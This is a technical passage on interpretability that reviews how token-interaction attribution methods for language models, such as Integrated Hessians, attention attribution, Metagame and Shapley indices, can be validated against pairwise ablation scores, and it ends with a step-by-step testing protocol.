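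The Hessian is therefore most likely to miss an interaction when the evidence is redundant. If several words already make a classifier confident, its probability is nearly flat at the intact text, and sometimes its logit is too. The gradient misses the individual words for the same reason. The conjunctions are easier to detect, at least in these examples, because the output is still changing at the intact text.

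The result for x · y also contradicts *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that calls the Shapley-Taylor index for pairs "a coalition-sampling approximation" of Integrated Hessians. With only two inputs, there is one context, so nothing has to be sampled and there is no sampling error. Yet the Shapley-Taylor index is 1, while Integrated Hessians gives 1/4 for one ordering of the pair and 1/2 for both together. The survey also uses x · y, with the same values and baseline, to show that attribution methods can disagree without error.

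The description would still be wrong if it allowed for a constant factor, because the ratio of the Shapley-Taylor index to Integrated Hessians is 2 for x · y, 1.5 for x · y · z and about 2.9 for the third function. The two methods give similar scores for long conjunctions. In a product of n inputs, each pair scores 2/(n(n − 1)) with the Shapley-Taylor index and 2/n² with Integrated Hessians, or 0.0053 and 0.0050 for 20 inputs. But if two words interact only with each other, the ratio stays at 2 however many other words the text contains.

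Sarpong and Commey also cite the first theorem of *Explaining Explanations* for the claim that Integrated Hessians is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms. In the 2020 preprint, that theorem bounds the number of points needed on the path and does not concern uniqueness.

### Scores for attention links

Because attention moves information between positions, the link between two positions looks like a natural place to measure interaction. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, apply Integrated Gradients to the attention weights instead of the word vectors. The score of a head's attention matrix Aₕ, as Li, Yang and colleagues write it, is

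Aₕ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂L(αA)/∂Aₕ dα,

where A stands for the attention weights, L is the loss or the logit of the prediction, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The path starts with all the weights at zero, when no information moves between positions, and ends at their actual values. Each entry of the result scores one link, from the position that attends to the position it attends to.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on BERT. They used it to identify the important attention heads and could remove the others with little loss of performance. They also connected the highest-scoring links in each layer into a tree that shows how information is combined, and used high-scoring patterns to construct inputs that mislead the model. The head-removal results are evidence that the scores identify components that matter, but removing heads doesn't test whether two linked words interact.

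Li, Yang and colleagues sum the link scores over all heads and call the result the interaction between two tokens. They use this sum in place of second derivatives, but it measures a different quantity. Suppose the position of "film" picks up information from "superb", with an attention weight that doesn't depend on the word "film", and the classifier adds this information to whatever "film" contributes. The link between the two words may get a high score, but their pairwise ablation score is zero because their effects are additive.

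The pairwise ablation score can also be large when neither word attends to the other. For example, the last position in a text may attend to "not" and "bad" separately, and the small network after the attention step may combine what it receives. A link score measures how much the output depends on one route for information, much like a leave-one-out score for that route, so it doesn't measure whether the effect of one word depends on another.

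Another problem is that every point before the end of the path is a state the model can't produce by itself. The softmax function makes each position's attention weights add up to 1, and shrinking them all towards zero breaks this rule.

In one case study, Li, Yang and colleagues examined a wrong answer from GPT-2 Large, which had been fine-tuned to learn from examples in its prompt. The question asked what people who postpone work must do to finish on time, and the model chose "antedate" instead of "hasten". The word "postpone" had a high interaction score with "antedate" and a low one with "hasten". They suggest that the model was matching related words and relying on associations from its original training. The scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that added up separate evidence from "postpone" and "antedate". Erasing the two words separately and together would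 help distinguish these explanations.

### Applying attribution to another attribution

Integrated Hessians explains one attribution with another of the same kind. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, generalise this idea to any method that scores tokens. They keep token i in place, mask different sets of the other tokens, and recompute the score of token i each time. Token j's Shapley value in this procedure measures how much j changes the score of i:

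Σ_S [φᵢ(S with i and j) − φᵢ(S with i)] / [(n − 1) · C(n − 2, size of S)],

where φᵢ is the score of token i, n is the number of tokens, and S runs over all sets of tokens that contain neither i nor j. The separate effect of token i is its score when everything else is masked. This separate effect and the influences of all the other tokens add up to the original score of token i.

Keeping token i in place fixes a flaw in Integrated Hessians that Baniecki and colleagues call leakage. Integrated Hessians varies both tokens at once, so it counts part of their interaction as separate effects. Baniecki and colleagues show this with f = x + x · y². At x = y = 1 the output is 2, of which 1 comes from x alone and 1 from the interaction.

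| Method | x alone | y alone | Influence of y on the score of x | Influence of x on the score of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 10/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Metagame with Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Metagame with Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Metagame with gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Integrated Hessians assigns y a separate effect of 4/9, although y does nothing when x is zero. The three Metagame versions separate the effects correctly. With Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, the two influences also add up to 1, the pairwise ablation score. With gradient times input, they add up to 3, because gradient-times-input scores don't add up to the output.

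Baniecki and colleagues prove that, for Shapley values, the two influences always add up to the Shapley-Taylor index. That version therefore averages over contexts and, like the index, gives 1/3 instead of 1 for two of the words in x · y · z.

The method's scores are also directional, so the influence of x on y can differ from the influence of y on x. This difference comes partly from the attribution method. For the same function, Integrated Gradients gives influences of 1/3 and 2/3, while Shapley values give 1/2 each. The pairwise ablation score is symmetric. Unequal influences don't show that information moves through the model from one word to the other.

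For language models, Baniecki and colleagues mainly use AttnLRP. Its token scores depend on the order in which a program multiplies numbers, as You and colleagues showed. The Metagame version's scores do too. For example, programs that compute (x · y) · z and x · (y · z) have identical outputs, but equal splitting gives x and y a combined influence of 1/4 in the first and 3/8 in the second.

One test used a transformer with 760 parameters that adds and subtracts whole numbers in the range −9 to 9. Baniecki and colleagues trained it to recognise a mask token, so that its output on a masked input approximates the average over the numbers or signs that could fill the masked positions. This largely avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. A minus sign should have no effect on its own, because it changes nothing until the next number is known. Integrated Hessians assigned it a separate effect,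 but the Metagame with Shapley values did not.

They then applied the method to Google's language model Gemma 3, averaging the scores over up to 100 tokens of each response. In a prompt about a recipe, AttnLRP ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, and the Metagame version added interactions between "is" and "vegan" and between "honey" and "butter". In a prompt about radiology, "embolism" increased the score of "pulmonary", but "pulmonary" decreased the score of "embolism". A single pairwise ablation score couldn't express both results. It's unclear which property of the model these results describe.

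Baniecki and colleagues also tested the method on prompts in which people had marked two to four pairs of interacting tokens, such as a negation and the word it negates, and measured how many of these interactions it recovered. Agreement with these labels measures plausibility more than faithfulness. They describe the language-model results as a qualitative demonstration on a few prompts, and say that a rigorous comparison would also need measurements of faithfulness.

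The method also does not save computation compared with erasure. It computes exact values only for prompts of fewer than 20 tokens and samples sets of tokens for longer ones. With AttnLRP, each set requires running the model on a masked text and then doing a backward pass. The method's scores therefore depend on the mask token and on how the model responds to masked texts, as well as on AttnLRP's rules for dividing credit.

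## Whether pairwise ablation can validate interaction scores

An approximate interaction score can be exactly right about the quantity it defines and still differ from the pairwise ablation score. The argument for using the pairwise ablation score as a reference anyway has four premises:

1. Two tokens interact if the effects of removing them don't add up.
2. The pairwise ablation score measures this failure to add up.
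3. The approximate method estimates the same quantity, with the same removal operator, context and output scale.
4. The model still carries out the computation that the researcher wants to explain when it runs on the erased texts.

If all four conditions hold, agreement is evidence that the approximate method correctly describes how the model combined the two tokens. The table shows what we can still conclude from a comparison when one condition fails.

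| What fails | What agreement shows | What disagreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Interaction" means something other than non-additive effects | Two different properties go together in these texts | Nothing about the accuracy of either score |
| The reference contains noise or the tokens' separate effects | Perhaps only that both scores favour important tokens | Perhaps only noise |
| Operator, context or scale differ | The approximation is a useful proxy here, but may not be elsewhere | Both scores may be correct |
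| Erasure triggers different behaviour | The method predicts responses to damaged texts | Either score may misdescribe the intact text |

### What counts as an interaction

The definition in the first premise is standard in statistics, where two variables interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In some methods, "interaction" means something else. Scores for attention links, for example, can be high for two words whose effects are additive, so erasing pairs can't prove such a score wrong.

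The second premise holds only if the researcher accounts for the effect of erasing each feature alone. Janizek and colleagues give the example of the function x₁ + x₂ + 0.1·x₃·x₄, with every input set to 1. Erasing x₁ and x₂ together lowers the output by 2, while erasing x₃ and x₄ together lowers it by only 0.1, although x₃ and x₄ are the only pair that interacts. They conclude that erasing both features doesn't isolate an interaction. This is true of the joint effect, but pairwise ablation also accounts for the separate effects, so it correctly scores the first pair 0 and the second 0.1.

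### Matching the operator, context and scale

A small change in the output scale can decide the result of a test. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) give an example in *Every Component Is a Lookup* using AttnLRP, whose token scores add up to whatever number the researcher starts from. When they started from GPT-2's raw logit for the predicted token, which is around −100, AttnLRP passed a deletion test on 6% of texts. When they first subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary, it passed on 99%. The subtraction doesn't change the model's probabilities, so both figures describe the same predictions.

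The measured interaction also depends on the strength of the intervention. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment on DNABERT-2, a model that fills in gaps in DNA sequences. Fully ablating two parts of its internal networks gave an interaction of 2.01, but suppressing each by half gave only 0.05. If the output depended on the product of the two parts, half suppression would have given a quarter of the full interaction, or about 0.50. Most of the interaction therefore appeared only close to complete removal. A second derivative at the intact state would probably greatly underestimate the full interaction, even though it would be accurate for small changes.

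### Whether erasure preserves the computation

Erasing tokens may produce inputs unlike anything in training, and part of the pairwise score then reflects the damage to the input. *AttributionLab* (2023) showed this problem in single-feature scores, using image data with a known ground truth. When the output changed because of the perturbation itself, and not because the changed pixels were important, erasure tests ranked attribution methods quite differently from the ground truth. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a given kind of intervention and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way.

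Familiar inputs don't guarantee the fourth premise, because a model can compensate for what is missing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured this in GPT-2 small on sentences about an event that lasted from one year to a later one, where the model has to supply the last two digits of the later year. The experiment erased MLPs, the small networks that follow each attention step. Erasing MLP1 lowered the difference between the logits of right and wrong answers by 0.374, and erasing MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. Erasing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so the pairwise ablation score is −0.216. The paper interprets this as evidence that the two MLPs overlap and that each matters more once the other is gone.

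If MLP2 does extra work only after MLP1 is removed, this interaction occurs only in the damaged model. A method that examines only the intact run can't detect this backup. Its disagreement with the pairwise ablation score would be an error in predicting the effect of removing MLP1, but not in describing the intact run.

### Methods that pass by construction

No other method can beat the pairwise ablation score in a test that uses that score as the reference, because the score agrees perfectly with itself. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) makes the same objection to deletion tests of single-token scores. When such a test erases only one token, it reduces to the leave-one-out score, so the test is itself an attribution method. It therefore measures how similar two methods are instead of how faithful either one is.

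Methods that are close to erasure have the same advantage. In a text of only two tokens, the Shapley interaction index and the pairwise ablation score are the same formula, so they must agree. Kang and colleagues fit SPEX to a model's outputs on masked texts, then measure its faithfulness by how well it predicts such outputs. SPEX predicted them much better than linear methods such as LIME, which shows that interactions help with the prediction. But the test would put a gradient-based method at a disadvantage, however much the method revealed about the intact text. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar case, in which evaluators check whether scores add up to the change in output, a test that methods with the completeness property pass automatically.

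This circularity is harmless if the aim is only to approximate erasure with less computation. But a circular test can't show that erasure is the right reference. To show that, researchers need a model whose interactions they know from another source.

Human annotations are a poor source of ground truth for interaction scores. The developers of SPEX compared its interactions with the supporting facts that annotators had marked for questions that require several facts. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators marked a flat set of words, while SPEX outputs combinations. A list of relevant words doesn't record which of them interact.

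### Synthetic data with planted interactions

In 2020, Janizek and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the interactions themselves. They generated 10 random features and made the label a weighted sum of 20 of the 45 possible pairwise interactions. Each dataset used one type of interaction: the product of the two features, their maximum, their minimum, or the cosine or hyperbolic tangent of their sum. A small network learned to predict the label almost perfectly.

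They then adapted the remove-and-retrain procedure that Hooker and colleagues had designed for single features. They multiplied the label's term for the top-ranked pair by random noise instead of erasing inputs, retrained the network five times and measured its error, then repeated this for each successive pair. The better the ranking, the faster the error should rise. Integrated Hessians, which uses derivatives, beat the plain Hessian and two methods based on the network's weights and layers. A sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which averages over many erasures, did as well as Integrated Hessians on this test but took far more computation.

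In a second test, Janizek and colleagues used five features and all ten pairs of them, weighted from 10 down to 1. They measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the true interactions, both averaged over the dataset and for single examples.

| Method | Products, averages | Products, single examples | Maxima and minima, averages | Maxima and minima, single examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
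| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Hessian | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.09 |

All three methods are perfect on averages, but explaining one output requires the right score for a single example. The low figures for single examples may be a problem with the reference rather than the methods. The "true interaction" for an example appears to be the whole value of a term, such as max(x₁, x₂) times its weight. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the maximum is 2, but its pairwise ablation score, with zero as the replacement, is 2 − 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. The two numbers differ because the value of the term includes each feature's separate effect.

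The result for the Shapley interaction index supports this explanation. When a label is a sum of pairwise terms, each pair's interaction is the same in every context. For a network that has learned the rule exactly, the index therefore equals the pairwise ablation score with the same replacement. Exact pairwise ablation would also have scored about 0.27, so this part of the test does not satisfy the first premise. For products, the whole term is an interaction if the replacement is zero, and the correlation is 0.99.

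The Hessian's 0.01 on products probably comes from a mismatch of scale. The second derivative of 10·x₁·x₂ is always 10, while the term is negative as often as positive. Multiplying the derivative by the two inputs would give the correct value. Janizek and colleagues list "inputs times Hessian" among their methods, but one would expect 0.01 from the Hessian alone.

### Formal languages with known rules

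Jumelet and Zuidema also trained their small networks on two languages harder than the one in which the first two symbols must match. One requires every round or square bracket to close correctly, and the other requires the second half of a string to mirror the first. A good measure should rank each symbol's partner first, and a score of 0.5 is again about chance.

| Measure | Brackets, zero vectors | Brackets, other bracket type | Brackets, samples that fit the rest | Mirrored strings, zero vectors | Mirrored strings, samples from valid strings |
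|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Joint effect of the pair | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | – | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | – | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The two Shapley indices recovered the rules when the replacements suited the language, and did little better than chance with zero vectors. An example using the pairwise ablation score, which Jumelet and Zuidema did not test, shows why. Suppose the network outputs 1 for a valid string of brackets and 0 for an invalid one. Replacing a round bracket with a square one makes the string invalid, and replacing its partner too makes it valid again. The score for partners is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Two brackets from different pairs score 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the replacements are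 zero vectors and the network outputs 0 for every string that contains one, all pairs score 1, so the score no longer distinguishes partners from other pairs.

The scores of 1 for unrelated brackets are also correct. A string is valid only if every bracket is right, so the effect of any bracket depends on all the others. Counting every nonzero score for a pair without a grammatical link as an error would therefore reject exact scores.

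The sign needs checking because, by the printed formula, replacing a bracket and its partner has a joint effect of 1 − 1 = 0, while replacing two unrelated brackets has a joint effect of 1. The partner should therefore rank last, so the perfect result presumably comes from a version that counts a small joint effect as a strong interaction.

Methods based on derivatives were unreliable. The Hessian scored only 0.41 on brackets and 0.52 on mirrored strings, though it scored 0.93 on the language with two matching symbols. On that language, Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 with replacements from valid strings but only 0.31 with replacements from invalid ones. Integrated Hessians was also close to chance at finding grammatical links in RoBERTa (0.58 with zero vectors and 0.52 with padding).

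These networks had a single layer of 20 hidden units, which is tiny even by 2023 standards. Jumelet and Zuidema consider it an open question whether a measure that works on such networks will also work on large language models. But their results show that measures of non-additivity can recover a known rule.

### Realistic edits in question answering

*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) replaces words with plausible alternatives instead of erasing them. In one example, RoBERTa answers "yes" when asked whether two films are both documentaries. Integrated Gradients gives high scores to both mentions of "documentary" in the text, which suggests that the model compares them. But the model still answers "yes" when "romance" replaces either mention or both, so it probably doesn't compare them.

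Ye and colleagues edited 50 such questions from HotpotQA by hand, producing four versions of each. They then tried to use the scores on the original version to predict whether any edit would change the answer. For methods that score pairs, they added up the scores of all pairs involving the edited words. Two further tests used inserted misleading sentences, one with 50 two-step HotpotQA questions and the other with 276 SQuAD questions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

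| Basis for the prediction | Yes/no questions | Two-step questions | SQuAD questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52 | 56 | 52 |
| Model's confidence | 64 | 66 | 58 |
| LIME (single tokens) | 72 | 74 | 68 |
| SHAP (single tokens) | 72 | 76 | 66 |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 56 | 62 | 59 |
| Attention attribution (pairs) | 66 | 72 | 69 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs) | 84 | 78 | 70 |

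For the last method, Ye and colleagues modified the one by Hao and colleagues. Their version scales the attention weights in one layer at a time, because changing a lower layer also changes what the higher layers attend to. Ye and colleagues suggest that Archipelago did badly because it masks almost the whole input, which can turn a question into nonsense.

Ye and colleagues conclude that pair scores suit question answering better than token scores, but the evidence is narrow. The 12-point lead on yes/no questions amounts to six questions out of 50, and the lead on two-step questions is one question. They chose each method's decision threshold to maximise its accuracy on the same questions. Only one method for scoring pairs did clearly better than LIME, and it scores attention links rather than measuring non-additivity. Because the researchers summed many pair scores, the test can't show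 whether any particular pair's score was right.

But their edits could provide a much more direct test. The pairwise ablation score can be computed from the four versions of a yes/no question, with a realistic word as the replacement. Let the output be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

| Model's rule | Both "documentary" | First replaced | Second replaced | Both replaced | Pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
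| Compares the two words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Checks only the first word | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers "yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ye and colleagues recorded only whether any answer changed, so they would count the model that checks one word as comparing both. The pairwise score distinguishes that model from one that does compare both. Realistic replacements also make the fourth premise more plausible, though some are still odd. Ye and colleagues mention that their edits imply a romance film about smoking.

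### Predicting the effect of knockouts

Chen and colleagues tested their interaction scores on larger models by checking whether the scores predict the damage from removing internal components. Their method, UNPACK, needs only one run of the model. It fixes the attention weights and each neuron's activity at their values from that run, which lets it divide each component's input among the earlier components that contributed to it.

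The interaction score between an earlier component and an attention head measures how much the component makes the head's attention scores differ between positions. For a later MLP, the score measures the size of the component's contribution to the inputs of the MLP's neurons. Chen and colleagues computed these scores on 1,000 sentences and summed them over all later heads or all later MLPs. To test the sums, they subtracted a component's output from the input of every later attention step or every later MLP and measured the change in perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) on 200 other sentences.

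They did this for five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 56 to 156 knockouts in each. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between score and damage was 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs and 0.72 to 0.86 for attention.

UNPACK doesn't use ablation, so the test isn't circular, and the correlations are high. But the test supports a claim about components rather than pairs. If a component has true scores of 3 and 1 with two later heads, and the method gives 1 and 3, the sum is still 4, so the test wouldn't detect the error. Each knockout removes only one component, so the results don't show whether two effects are additive. The scores also have no sign.

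The correlations may also be somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues chose five components per layer to cover the range of scores, which tends to give higher correlations than choosing at random. The size of each component's output would be a useful baseline, since a component with a large output is likely both to have a high score and to cause damage when knocked out.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing individual connections. Earlier research had used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another, to find how GPT-2 small identifies the right name in sentences about two people. Chen and colleagues traced credit for the answer backwards through UNPACK's network of contributions. For three connections known from path patching, the expected type of attention head appeared in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better.

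These ranks exclude first-layer heads, which received high credit whether or not the sentence required the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that a component's contribution to an output can differ from the causal effect of removing it. Contribution scores and pairwise ablation scores may therefore disagree even when both are accurate.

### A sound test, step by step

1. **Match the two quantities.** Use the same removal operator, context and output scale for both scores. If a method averages over contexts, compare it with an average of pairwise scores over the same contexts, weighted in the same way. The removal operator should also produce inputs that the model can process normally.

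2. **Repeat the test with a second operator.** *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* did this for the MLPs in GPT-2 small, replacing their outputs first with averages and then with values from another prompt, over 1,000 pairs of prompts. The same pattern appeared both times, so the overlap between MLP1 and MLP2 is unlikely to come from one choice of replacement. If the ranking of approximate methods changes with the operator, the test doesn't support a general claim about which method is better.

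3. **Compare with simple baselines.** Important tokens tend to appear in high-scoring pairs, and Singhvi and colleagues found that nearby tokens interact more. An approximate interaction score should therefore predict the reference better than the sum of two single-token scores, and better than the distance between the tokens. In a test on eight Gemma 3 models, Baniecki and colleagues used the absolute value of the sum as their baseline. If "not" scores 3 and "bad" scores −3, this gives 0, so the baseline fails on just the kind of pair that an interaction method should find. Adding the absolute values gives 6 and makes a harder baseline, so it's best to report both.

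One can also check whether pair scores improve predictions for new combinations of erasures. *Structure is not mechanism* fitted a flexible additive model of DNABERT-2's responses and then added terms for all 45 pairs of ten internal parts. The pair terms substantially improved predictions for 20 combinations not used in fitting. The largest term was for the pair that had shown the interaction of 2.01.

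4. **Report strong pairs separately.** Suppose that 5 of the 190 pairs in a text of 20 tokens interact strongly. A method that ranks those five perfectly and the others at random has an expected rank correlation of only 0.08 with the reference. A method that puts the five at the bottom and ranks the others perfectly gets 0.85. Most users would want the first method, so the report should say how many of the strongest pairs each method found.

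5. **Check the sign as well as the size.** A method that confuses redundancy with conjunction can still get every absolute value right. The sign doesn't follow from the single effects either. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, erased an attention head and an MLP together on three prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. One candidate rule was that the joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects when that sum is positive, and falls short of it when the sum is negative. The rule worked on two prompts. On the third, both single effects were positive, but the joint effect was 0.117 smaller than their sum. Three cases can't settle the question, but Khemais also gives a mathematical reason to expect no simple rule.

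6. **Measure the noise.** If the four outputs have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the pairwise score has a standard deviation of √4·σ = 2σ. A single erasure uses two outputs and has √2·σ, or about 1.4σ. If the errors come only from sampling replacement words, the output on the intact text is exact, and the figures are 1.7σ and σ.

With σ = 0.05, about 9 of 190 pairs that don't interact would score above 0.2 or below −0.2 by chance. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the noise in the measured scores, even a perfect approximation would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the measured scores. Repeated runs don't reveal every error. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can only represent values 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, so rounding alone can produce a small interaction.

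Too few texts cause a similar problem. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions between important neurons on 16 prompts, using 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. For each prompt, it compared the summed interactions with how far the single-neuron effects fell short, and found correlations of 0.20 and 0.18. The paper calls the interactions "noisy rather than coherent", but with 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.6.

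7. **Sample some triples.** Erase a third token and measure the pairwise score again. If the score changes, as it does for "break" and "leg" when "a" is missing, the three tokens interact as a group. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that interactions of different orders can reinforce or cancel one another when several components are missing, so accurate pair scores alone may not predict the result of a larger erasure.

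A text of 20 tokens has 1,140 triples, and each triple score combines eight outputs, which raises its standard deviation to 2.8σ. Scoring a sample of triples is therefore more practical than scoring them all. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) found that interactions among many tokens were usually close to zero in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B. But a few groups can interact strongly even when the average is near zero, so the sample should include triples built around the strongest pairs as well as random ones.
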